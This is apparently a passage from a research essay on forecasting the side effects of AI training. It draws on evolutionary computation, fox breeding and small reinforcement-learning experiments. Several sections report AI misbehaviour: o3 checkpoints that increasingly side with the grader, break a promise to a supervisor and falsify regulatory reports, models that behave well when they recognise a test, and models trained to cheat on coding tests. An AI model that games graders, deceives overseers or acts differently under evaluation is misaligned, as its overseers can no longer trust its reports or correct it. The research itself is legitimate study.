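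Another prior, against keeping what training doesn't use, may matter more for byproducts. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a schemer that never has reason to do anything in training except earn reward might lose its other goals through disuse. A sensible rule could lose its exceptions in the same way. For example, if the rule is to skip the test suite unless a change is risky, and no training job involves a risky change, a simpler network would do without the exception. Unlike the effect of pretraining, this effect does not fade as training continues.

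### Selection by developers

Before releasing a model, companies repeatedly test it and change its training when they dislike the results, which also selects for some motives over others. Under this selection, a pure reward-seeker is no longer maximally fit, because a developer can expose it by offering a reward for a harmful act. The motives that survive are either the ones the developer wanted or ones that make the model good at passing the tests.

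Repeated testing can also leave a byproduct. A developer who keeps finding bad behaviour may train on near copies of the tests, and so teach the model to behave well when it recognises a test. According to the essay, something like this seems to have happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Resource habits probably survive selection more easily. An agent that stops early and reports success looks cheap and fast, so a developer who compares candidates on cost per task may prefer it. Only a test in which stopping early causes a visible failure would count against the habit.

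### Path-dependence and reflection

The diagram shows one typical episode, so it leaves out the order of events, which may matter. For example, an AI might try a hack early in training, get caught, and never try it again, even though a subtler version would have earned reward. Mallen and Shlegeris find such path-dependence somewhat plausible and concede that the causal model would then be of little help. This limitation matters more for byproducts than for hacks, because a harmless habit earns the same reward as its alternatives, and Geodesic's toy model showed that the starting point has its most lasting effect in such cases.

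Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the model leaves out reflection, which he expected to be among the main forces shaping the motives of powerful AI systems. People often change their behavior by reflecting on it. For example, someone who notices a habit of interrupting others may decide to stop, at a time that no one could have predicted from their past rewards.

Mallen has since agreed that the omission is important and that reflection might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. He noted that much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection among their distant ancestors, and he expects something similar in AI systems once they have better memory and can pass lessons to one another. He still thinks the model is useful in the short to medium term.

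Reflection could remove a byproduct or spread it. An agent that reads its own logs might notice that it skips tests and correct itself. Or it might leave a note in shared memory that the test suite is slow and rarely finds anything, and agents that never had the habit would then skip the suite too.

### Giving copies of o3 opposite beliefs

Reward-seeking is a good test of the causal model. It is a byproduct when developers wanted an agent that solves tasks and got one that tries to score well with the grader, and under the model it is among the fittest motives. It is also hard to observe, because a reward-seeker and an agent that honestly works on the task act alike wherever the grader rewards what the developer wanted.

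Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what the model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that presented the false belief as true, and trained the model further on them. They did not write the belief into the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve it or take it for a test. The documents described what various parties prefer but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model could not just copy the behaviour.

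Their first attempts gave the model a belief about one party only, and failed. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotes may conclude that users like them too, and use them to please the users. The researchers therefore put two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants style f and users want the opposite, while another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use f:

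gap = R(grader wants f, users want not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, users want f)

where R is the rate of f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons the researchers converted the rates to log-odds first, so that a style that is already very common or very rare can still register a change.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law on code style. The researchers trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

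The gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents, every gap should have grown, so that explanation is unlikely. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about broken promises, but the evidence was mixed on a standard set of agentic programming exercises and on coding tasks that involved a moral dilemma.

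Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In the promise task, the agent has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the job only by using that tool. Some copies of the agent learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
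|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. A second task, which pressures the agent to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it had read any of the documents, so that figure does not show that the documents corrupted it. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, and it then kept its word even though the leadership supposedly wanted the job finished.

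### How far the o3 result supports the model

The method passed some checks. The researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, it was slightly off for the version trained to please users, which still leaned towards the grader. The researchers also tested two models that the safety group Redwood Research had trained until they cheated on coding tests. On one style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

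The behavioral selection model would predict the rise over the o3 run, but this was not a blind forecast, because two members of the team had already reported that o3 reasoned more about graders later in the same run. Some measures also rose little. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints tested mentioned the grader in 30 and 32 per cent of transcripts.

The experiment also can't show which kind of motive the model has. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both valuing approval for its own sake and wanting it in order to gain influence later. A kludge with the rule "in coding tasks, do what the grader likes" would explain most of the numbers. That rule would not explain the falsified reports, which suggest that the tendency extends beyond code, but a kludge can always include another rule like it. The result does show, though only in a single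 run, that a tendency nobody asked for grew while the company was training for something else.

### A null result on Olmo 3

On 4 December 2026, vigji published an attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, made during a course in AI safety research. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, is an open model with checkpoints from before and after RLVR. Outsiders can trace its whole training back to the data, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for o3.

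Olmo may simply not have become a reward-seeker. OpenAI's run was probably much longer and drew on a wider range of tasks, so if varied training favours reward-seeking, as Apollo Research's framework predicts, Olmo's training would have favoured it less. Olmo's training before RLVR, which included a stage that teaches a model to prefer better answers over worse ones, might also have given it dispositions that compete with reward-seeking. A reader of the o3 team's forum summary, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, made the related point that safety training should make a model lean more towards the developer, but noted that gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader despite its safety training.

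It is less likely that Olmo learned nothing about being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracked how often the model remarks that it may be under evaluation. The rate was about 1 per cent in pretraining, rose sharply with SFT, collapsed in the preference stage and rose again with RLVR. It roughly doubled between two versions that differ only by about three more weeks of RLVR. So RLVR did make Olmo more alert to tests, but a model can recognize a test without caring about the grader.

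The measurement could also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model may reflect a poor setup. The signal can also be faint. In Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat, the gap was only 15 points. The best way to check the null result is to train a copy of Olmo to please its grader and apply the same documents to it. If the method detects this disposition in the copy but not in the ordinary model, the null result counts as evidence about Olmo. Until then, the two studies together support the claim that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but there is no good basis yet for saying which runs will.

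### What past behaviour can rule out

The o3 team had to alter the model's beliefs because watching it work would not have been enough. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a general result of this kind about what an observer who has seen an agent act in one environment can conclude about its choices in a changed one.

Their assumptions favor the observer. The agent acts as if it had a model of the world, and it always picks the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. Its beliefs about the effects of each action are correct in the training environment, a condition they call grounding. The observer sees the situations, the actions and the resulting utility, and has seen every action taken at least sometimes. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action in the new environment,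 and strongly predictable if only one action remains.

Even then, prediction can fail completely. In one example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. A hospital then wants to use it on patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Two models of the world agree on everything observed so far but differ on these new patients. In the first model, treatment 1 has an 80 per cent chance of success and treatment 0 has a 20 per cent chance. In the second, treatment 1 has a 40 per cent chance and treatment 0 has an 80 per cent chance. The AI could hold either model, so nobody can tell from its record which treatment it will choose.

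Their theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule something out. The simplest version applies to the coding agent. Suppose that some projects in training had slow test suites, and that a company now runs the agent on an old machine where every suite is slow. Utility is 1 if the agent fixes the bug and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent has no other information about the job, the observer can rule out skipping the suite exactly when

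P_run(slow, fixed) + P_skip(slow, not fixed) > 1

Here P_run gives the probabilities in training when the agent runs the suite, and P_skip gives them when it skips. Suppose that on slow projects, running the suite leads to a fix 90 per cent of the time and skipping it leads to a fix 40 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of training projects were slow, the sum is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds 1, so the agent will not skip. If half were slow, the sum is 0.75 and the observer can't exclude either choice. When the new condition held in half of training or less, the sum can never exceed 1, however good the agent's record.

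The condition is so strict because it allows for any belief that fits the data. For example, the agent might believe that on projects whose suites used to be fast, running a slow suite never helps and skipping it always works. That belief would be strange, but nothing in the agent's past behaviour contradicts it. An observer who also knows how the agent was trained, or can inspect the network, may be able to rule out such beliefs and predict more.

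The theorem doesn't fit byproduct dispositions well, because it assumes an agent that does what it thinks best. If the agent dislikes waiting, its utility has to include the wait, and the observer has to know how much the agent dislikes it. If the agent skips slow tests out of habit, the theorem doesn't apply. Prediction may even be easier in that case, because an agent that always skips tests will skip them on the old machine too, but the observer has to know that it always skips. An observer who has only seen it skip slow suites can't tell whether it skips every suite or only slow ones, and would have to speed one up to see if the agent still skips it.

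## Evidence from evolutionary computation and selective breeding

Researchers who evolve computer programs can change the conditions that a finished agent faces, and they can also change one feature of the selection itself, rerun the whole evolution fifty times and compare the results. Hardly anyone can afford to repeat the training of a large language model that way.

Evolutionary computation is a family of methods that improve designs by copying and selection. The computer generates a population of random candidates, such as small neural networks or programs, and gives each one a score called its fitness. Fitter candidates leave more copies, the copies contain random changes called mutations, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of generations. In some versions, two parents also exchange parts, which is called crossover. Fitness plays the same role as reward in reinforcement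 learning, but mutations are random, whereas a reinforcement learning update moves the policy in a direction that should raise the reward. Most of the classic experiments date from the 1990s to the early 2010s, and their networks and programs are tiny by current standards.

### A cost on connections

A network is modular if its nodes form clusters with many connections within them and few between them. Neuroscientists since Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899 have suggested that pressure to save wiring might make brains modular as a side effect. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested this idea by evolving networks.

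Each network received input from an artificial retina of eight pixels and had to output whether the left and right halves both contained an object. In 50 runs, selection depended on accuracy alone. In another 50, it also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. This cost affected selection only a quarter of the time, so accuracy remained the stronger pressure. Each run had 1,000 networks per generation and lasted 25,000 generations.

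| Median result, unless stated | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Accuracy of the best network | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The modularity score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number one would expect in a random network of the same size.

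Clune and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the rise in modularity. When they replaced the penalty on connections with a random number, so that selection still had a second target, modularity did not rise in the same way. Making mutations that remove a connection ten times as likely as mutations that add one did not produce the effect either. The penalty also raised modularity, though by less, on a problem that needs all eight pixels at once.

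The explanation is that networks that solve the task perfectly exist at nearly every combination of connection cost and modularity, so selection for accuracy does not favor modular ones. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, however, nearly all are modular. Clune and colleagues found signs of the same correlation in randomly generated networks that could not solve anything. A researcher could therefore have measured it before evolving any networks, much as the Beam engineers graded answers from a checkpoint before they began reinforcement learning.

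*The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) describes a confirmation of this result in the design of communication networks on computer chips, where weighting cost more heavily gave more modular layouts. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that connection costs also produce hierarchy, meaning modules built out of smaller modules. Without the cost, hierarchy did not evolve even when the task was hierarchical.

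This is about as good as forecasts of byproducts get, but it predicts structure rather than a disposition. The closest thing to a disposition in these experiments is how fast the networks adapt, which nobody selected for. The connection cost still applied after the networks moved to the new task, so the experiment doesn't show whether modularity would survive without it. Clune and colleagues were tempted to call modularity a spandrel, but they also thought selection might later favor it because it speeds up adaptation.

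A developer could use the same method for an agent that will be trained with a token penalty. The developer would check whether the starting model's successful transcripts that use fewer tokens also touch fewer files. If they do, the penalty should push the agent towards locality, and the developer can record that prediction before training.

### Noise in copying

In the retina experiment, the pressure was an explicit term in the selection rule, but a pressure can also come from the copying process. A genotype (one version of a genome) that replicates fast may still lose if most of its mutated offspring are defective. A theory from the 1970s predicts that at high mutation rates, the group of related genotypes with the best average replication rate wins.

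Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and colleagues tested this prediction in 2001 with digital organisms, which are self-replicating programs that compete for processor time. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors under identical conditions, except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant genotype from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then had the two genotypes in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster replicator won at low rates and the slower one won once the rate was high enough.

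A genotype that replicates more slowly can win at high mutation rates if fewer of its mutations are fatal. Suppose one genotype replicates at rate 1.5 and 80 per cent of its mutations are fatal, while another replicates at rate 1 and 30 per cent are fatal. If the other mutations have no effect and each copy carries U mutations on average, the two lines grow in proportion to 1.5·e^(−0.8U) and e^(−0.3U). These are equal at U = ln 1.5/0.5, or about 0.81 mutations per copy, and above that the slower genotype wins. Wilke's team called this "survival of the flattest" because the winner has a lower but flatter fitness peak, where a random mutation does little harm.

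The experiment shows that robustness can beat speed, but not how often robustness evolves, because the researchers staged contests only between pairs that already differed a lot in speed. The fitness function had no term for robustness, so a forecaster who listed only the terms of the reward as training pressures would have missed the pressure toward robustness. Training a neural network is also noisy, for instance because each update uses a small sample of answers, but that noise differs from random edits to a program, so the calculation above does not directly apply.

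### Programs that grow for no benefit

Genetic programming evolves computer programs, usually stored as trees, and crossover swaps branches between two parents. In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that the average program stayed about the same size for a while and then grew rapidly, with little or no gain in fitness. They called this bloat. Nobody had forecast this growing use of resources, and researchers proposed explanations only afterward.

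One explanation for bloat is that useless code protects a program. If most of a program's tree does nothing, a random swap will probably land in the useless part and leave the offspring working. Another is that crossover keeps producing very small programs that cannot solve the problem, so the survivors in each generation are larger than average. Both explanations imply that selection causes bloat. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) recounts direct evidence for this from Tackett, who found in 1994 that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection and did not bloat at all when the experimenter ignored fitness.

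Once researchers understood this much, they could forecast the effect of a size penalty quite precisely. Let ℓ be a program's size and F its fitness, and select on F − cℓ instead of F. With ordinary crossover, which removes as much code as it adds on average, the mean size changes only through selection, in proportion to

Cov(ℓ, F − cℓ) = Cov(ℓ, F) − c·Var(ℓ)

This is zero when c = Cov(ℓ, F)/Var(ℓ). The same ratio gave the penalty for skipping the test suite, and it also changes during the run. When researchers recalculated c every generation, the average program size stayed close to its starting value for 500 generations, and they could also make the average follow a wave. With a constant c they had only partial control. Programs still bloated if c was too small, and if it was too large, the population came to consist of tiny programs that solved nothing.

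Hard limits on program size also had a side effect in the many early systems that replaced an oversized offspring with a copy of its parent. Parents just under the limit produced oversized offspring most often, so the system copied them most often, and the population filled up with programs close to the limit. Limits on depth produced bushy trees, and limits on total size produced long, thin ones. The cause was the way these systems handled oversized offspring, and giving those offspring a fitness of zero removed it. Developers who train language models make a similar decision when they choose how to treat attempts that run out of time.

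Bloat is also limited, at least in simple cases. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) proves that, for a basic algorithm on two artificial problems, the trees exceed the necessary size only by a slowly growing factor, even with no preference for small programs. The analysis suggests making deletions more likely than insertions as an easy remedy. A similar bias toward deletions did not change the number of connections in the retina networks, so the remedy may depend on the problem.

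### When a language model writes the mutations

In newer systems, a language model proposes the changes, on the theory that sensible edits work better than random ones. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied what such edits do without selection. They had language models from several families mutate a program repeatedly, using various prompts, and kept every result regardless of quality.

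In 87 per cent of the chains, more than 93 per cent of mutations produced a program structure that had appeared before. Most of the variation came from swapping small parts at the ends of branches while the template stayed the same. Traditional random mutation of subtrees did not converge to a comparable degree.

Tackett's control and this one both remove selection, but bloat disappears in the first, while the sameness of language model mutations remains in the second. A researcher who saw only the final population of a system that uses language model mutations might attribute a preference to the fitness function when it came from the model. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a habit in the finished agent may come from the starting model rather than the reward. Running the sampling process with the reward switched off takes little effort and can help identify the source.

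### Surprises that made sense afterwards

Some evolutionary experiments produced results that baffled the people who ran them. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* described a circuit that evolved on a real reconfigurable chip instead of in a simulation. Its task was to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz signal (Elektor, *Circuit Shorts*, 2021). In 1996, after thousands of generations, the circuit could do this without a clock or any external components, using an area of only 100 logic cells.

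Some of those cells had no connection leading to the output, yet fixing them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. It also performed worse when Thompson moved it to a different part of the chip. The design relied on physical properties of one piece of silicon that digital engineers normally choose to ignore.

Every fitness test ran on the same patch of the same chip, so relying on the quirks of that patch did not lower a design's score. One could have predicted beforehand that the circuit might come to rely on anything that stayed constant during selection, but not that it would need those particular disconnected cells. A coding agent that trains in a single sandbox might likewise come to rely on whatever stays constant there. Its developer can list those constants, such as the operating system or disk speed, and then vary each one in testing.

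*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects many more such stories. Karl Sims selected virtual creatures for speed, hoping they would evolve to walk, but they evolved into tall towers that gained speed by falling over. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed those that replicated faster than their parents. Organisms soon evolved that did not replicate when they received the test environment's inputs, but replicated quickly everywhere else. Ofria then made the test inputs look like ordinary ones. The next organisms sped up only some of the time, at random, which gave them a chance of passing the test.

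These two stories are about reward hacking more than byproduct dispositions, since falling over scored well on speed and playing dead passed the test. A collection of surprises also leaves out the runs that went as expected, so nobody can use it to estimate how often forecasts fail.

### When every copy shares the same luck

Selection can also leave a tendency that looks foolish in each individual. In 2011 Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published a model of how this happens, and *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies it to AI agents.

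Take a lineage, meaning a population of copies of one agent. In every generation each copy chooses option A or option B. With probability p the environment rewards A, and otherwise it rewards B, and the outcome is the same for all copies. A copy that chose the rewarded option leaves m copies, and any other copy leaves none. If a share f of the lineage chooses A, the lineage grows by a factor of m·f when A pays and m·(1 − f) when B pays. These factors multiply from one generation to the next, so long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms:

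g(f) = ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The slope of g is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f). It falls as f rises and equals zero only at f = p, so growth is highest when the lineage makes each choice as often as the environment rewards it.

Suppose p = 0.7. An individual does best by always choosing A, which succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A copy that chooses A with probability 0.7 succeeds in only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of generations. But a lineage in which every copy chooses A dies out the first time B succeeds instead. With m = 2, a lineage that splits 70/30 between A and B grows by about 9 per cent per generation in the long run, while one that splits 90/10 shrinks by about 7 per cent.

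This result depends on the copies sharing the same luck. If each copy faced an independent draw, the lineage would grow by m(0.7f + 0.3(1 − f)) every generation, and choosing A every time would be best for the lineage too. If the copies share the outcome only some of the time, the best f lies between the optima for those two cases. For p = 0.8, Brennan and colleagues calculate an optimum of 0.88 when all copies share the outcome half of the time.

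In Brennan and colleagues' application, A is finishing the assigned task and B is following a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. If a sandbox rewards only finished tasks, then p = 1, and selection favours copies that always finish the task. In an environment where people sometimes reward following the rule instead, a lineage of such copies disappears the first time they do. Brennan and colleagues also study agents that learn the balance from experience. The more experience an agent has with human judgments, the more sandbox training it takes to reverse what it learned, though violations can appear well before the reversal is complete. An agent with limited memory loses its restraint sooner. Experiments with small neural networks illustrate these effects, but Brennan and colleagues do not claim that deployed language models work the same way.

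That caution is warranted because a lineage that always chooses A can die out in the model, whereas GRPO never deletes a policy, even when all the answers to a prompt fail. If the reward favours A 70 per cent of the time, the policy should drift towards always choosing A, because A earns more on average. The model of Brennan and colleagues fits better at the level of a company deciding whether to keep or withdraw a whole family of deployed agents after a failure they all share.

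### Breeding foxes for tameness

Animal breeders knew about the side effects of selection long before researchers evolved circuits. Soubki and colleagues quote Darwin's warning that a breeder who keeps selecting for one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". Dogs, pigs and other domestic animals often have white patches, floppy ears or curly tails that their wild relatives lack. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev proposed that such traits are a byproduct of selection for tameness, and in 1959 he began testing this prediction on silver foxes from fur farms.

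The experiment started with 30 males and 100 females. In each generation the team recorded how young foxes reacted to a person who offered food and tried to touch them, and bred only from the tamest, roughly 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females. By the tenth generation 18 per cent of the pups eagerly sought human contact, and by the twentieth 35 per cent did. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the work, reported in 1999 that about 12 per cent of the selected foxes had a white patch on the head, compared with 0.7 per cent of ordinary farm foxes. Floppy ears, which popular accounts often mention, were rare in both groups, at 0.23 per cent of the selected foxes and 0.17 per cent of the farm foxes.

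Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged the usual reading of Belyaev's fox experiment in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that breeders on Prince Edward Island in Canada had raised since the late nineteenth century, and tame and spotted foxes lived on those farms decades before the experiment. So some of the supposed byproducts were present at the start, and breeding from a small number of animals could have made them common by chance. Lord's team also found little evidence that domestic species in general share the syndrome's full set of traits. Trut and colleagues published a rebuttal, but neither side disputes that the selected foxes became much tamer.

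The forecast about behaviour succeeded, but the forecast about byproducts is in doubt, mainly because the starting population had a history that could explain them. A developer who attributes an agent's habit to reinforcement learning could be wrong for the same reason, since the habit may predate that training. To support the attribution, the developer needs to measure the habit in the starting checkpoint and compare the agent with several runs trained on a different reward.

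### Whether evolution is a fair guide to AI training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known argument from evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection shaped humans only for reproduction, yet humans invented contraception and use it gladly. They argue that since so much selection for one result produced creatures that want other things, gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers in small steps to improve its score, will not reliably produce an AI that wants what its developers trained it for.

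Some defenders of the analogy make a weaker claim, using evolution only as one example of a general point. They argue that we can't tell from a system's high performance on a target how it achieves that performance, so we can't infer much about what it will do in new conditions. The theorem of Bellot and colleagues supports that point without relying on biology.

The comparison also has a mathematical basis. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) derives natural selection, stochastic gradient descent (which estimates each step from a sample of data) and Adam, a widely used refinement of it, as special cases of one process. But this doesn't guarantee that breeding and training will have similar results, because the covariance that goes into the Price equation may be quite different for foxes and for language models.

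The essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects the analogy between evolution and AI training. It mainly disputes the prediction that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead of the methods that keep AI systems safe, as human abilities leapt ahead of anything evolution had produced before. The essay argues that evolution adjusted genomes, each of which built a brain that learned from scratch. At two updates per second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates before evolution makes one, and in most species everything the brain has learned is lost at death. Humans got around this loss by passing on what they learned through culture, and their progress accelerated sharply. AI developers keep the network that learns, so their training process has no similar loss to overcome.

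The same argument applies to contraception. The essay treats ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs, because modern humans' brains learned in the modern world from birth, not in an ancestral environment before being deployed in the modern one. On this view, the gap between their behaviour is not evidence about how one trained system behaves in a new setting.

Other critics prefer to compare training to selective breeding. A breeder, like a developer, chooses the conditions and the trait to reward, and breeding produced dogs that live fairly well with people. But the comparison overstates a breeder's control, because breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, while gradient descent can adjust every weight in a network at each step. Some would drop the analogies altogether, since researchers can now experiment on AI systems directly.

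*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that an evolutionary result is no evidence about AI if the cause of that result is absent from AI development. This rule excludes less than the title suggests. It does exclude the crossover explanation of bloat as evidence about why a language model writes long answers, because gradient descent does not swap branches between parents. But networks that would incur only a small penalty for their connections tend to be modular even when generated at random, so training with that penalty could favor modularity under gradient descent as well as under evolution.

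## Experiments with small reinforcement learning agents

Researchers train small reinforcement learning agents by gradient descent, as they do language models, but a run may take only a day on a desktop computer. They can therefore change one penalty, retrain from scratch and compare the results. Most of these agents move through grids, mazes or simple video games, where researchers can often calculate the best policy and see how far the trained agent departs from it.

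### The best policy under a time cost

Suppose an agent can collect either a reward of 7 that is 5 steps away or a reward of 10 that is 50 steps away. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the nearer reward is worth 7 × 0.99⁵ = 6.66 and the farther one is worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.05, so the best policy takes the nearer one. The two are worth the same when γ⁴⁵ = 0.7, or γ ≈ 0.992. If a developer raised γ to 0.995, the best policy would take the farther one.

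A direct penalty for time works similarly. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and each second subtracts 0.005. A tool that takes 2 seconds and succeeds 80 per cent of the time earns 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 on average. A tool that takes 20 seconds and succeeds with probability p earns p − 0.10 on average, so it is worth using only if p is above 0.89, which is 9 percentage points better than the quick tool. This margin is the penalty per second multiplied by the extra 18 seconds. If the quick tool succeeds more than 91 per cent of the time, even a 20-second tool that always succeeds earns less on average.

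Both calculations give the policy that scores best in training, but they don't show that training will find it or that the agent will still choose the quick tool once the charge is gone. Only an experiment can settle those questions, preferably one in which the agent can observe that the charge has changed.

### Time limits

Designers often cut training episodes short so that the agent encounters more varied situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) found in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that this can change what an agent prefers. One of their examples is a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move has a reward of -1, standing still has a reward of 0, and the episode ends after three steps. They trained three versions of the agent.

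| How the agent learned from the time limit | What it did after training |
|---|---|
| Treated the cut-off as a real ending and had no clock | Headed for the nearest goal, even with too little time to reach it |
| Treated the cut-off as a real ending and could see the time left | Headed for the nearest goal if there was time, and otherwise stood still |
| Treated the cut-off as an interruption and counted the estimated value of carrying on | Headed for the goal worth 50 |

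An agent that can't observe the time can't tell its first step from its last. A third of its moves fall on the last step, so only about two thirds of the next square's value counts towards the value of the present one. By Pardo and colleagues' formula, the larger goal is worth 49 from the adjacent square, about 31 from two steps away, 20 from three and 12 from four, while the smaller goal is worth 19 from the adjacent square. The researchers had set the discount factor to 0.99, but the time limit lowered its effective value to about 0.66. If they had imposed the limit only to vary the agent's experience, its preference for the nearest goal would be a byproduct.

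The same team trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. With a limit of 300 steps and a view of the clock, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, which gained distance but would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued. When the researchers treated the cut-off as an interruption instead, a robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. To predict whether an agent will stop early, a developer therefore needs to know how the update rule handles the cut-off as well as how long the training episodes were.

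In another of their tasks, a driver is stuck behind a line of cars. Waiting gives a 50 per cent chance of moving up one place, while overtaking gives an 80 per cent chance of moving up and a 10 per cent chance of a crash. Agents with a clock adjusted their risks to the time left, but agents without one each settled into a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking, and the mixture varied with the random seed. So even when a setup makes some fixed habit likely, it may not determine which one.

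*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) studied agents that had to decide when to leave one patch of rewards and travel to another. It found that the agents came close to the best policy after accounting for discounting. Discounting lowers the value of the delayed rewards in the next patch, which gives an agent a reason to stay longer in the present one. An observer who ignored discounting could mistake this sensible response to training for a habit of staying put.

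### Energy, keys and food

In 1981 the biologists Hoyt and Taylor argued that horses change gait as they speed up in order to save energy. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a four-legged robot would develop such gaits by itself. The reward favoured moving straight ahead at a target speed and staying upright, and penalised the mechanical work of the robot's 12 motors. It included no term for the order of the footsteps.

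In simulation, the robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, to trot with diagonal legs together at 0.9, and to bounce, with all its feet off the ground for about half of each cycle, at 1.5. Without the energy penalty, it tapped its feet rapidly at every speed. The researchers also programmed the three gaits by hand and measured their energy use across a range of speeds. Each gait used less energy than the other two at the speed where it had emerged in training. A developer could take these measurements before training and use them to forecast this byproduct.

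The energy penalty produced good gaits only when the simulated ground was slightly uneven. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs with the same penalty produced tilted, unstable gaits. When the researchers trained one policy for all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it kept trotting at high speeds where bouncing would have used less energy.

The gaits worked on a real robot without further training. The walk and the trot also worked with a load of 1 kilogram, twice the heaviest used in training those gaits. The team did not test the bounce with a load because nobody could have caught the robot in time. These tests changed the robot's body and surroundings but not the penalty for using energy, so they don't show whether the gaits are resource habits.

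In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. It could see both the keys and the chests, so it had the information it needed to change its behaviour. Matthew Barnett had predicted this kind of failure in 2019, when he proposed the environment as a simple way to show it.

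Habits are harder to forecast in a richer environment. In ForageWorld, a simulated grid of 96 by 96 squares, an agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators, and can see only the 9 by 11 squares around it. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) gave the agent a reward of 0.5 per step while its health, food, water and energy were all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that fell below half. Filling up further added no reward. The trained agents ate about once every 95 steps and slept for about 26 per cent of the time. Testing whether these rates are resource habits would require making food or sleep harder to get and seeing if the rates change.

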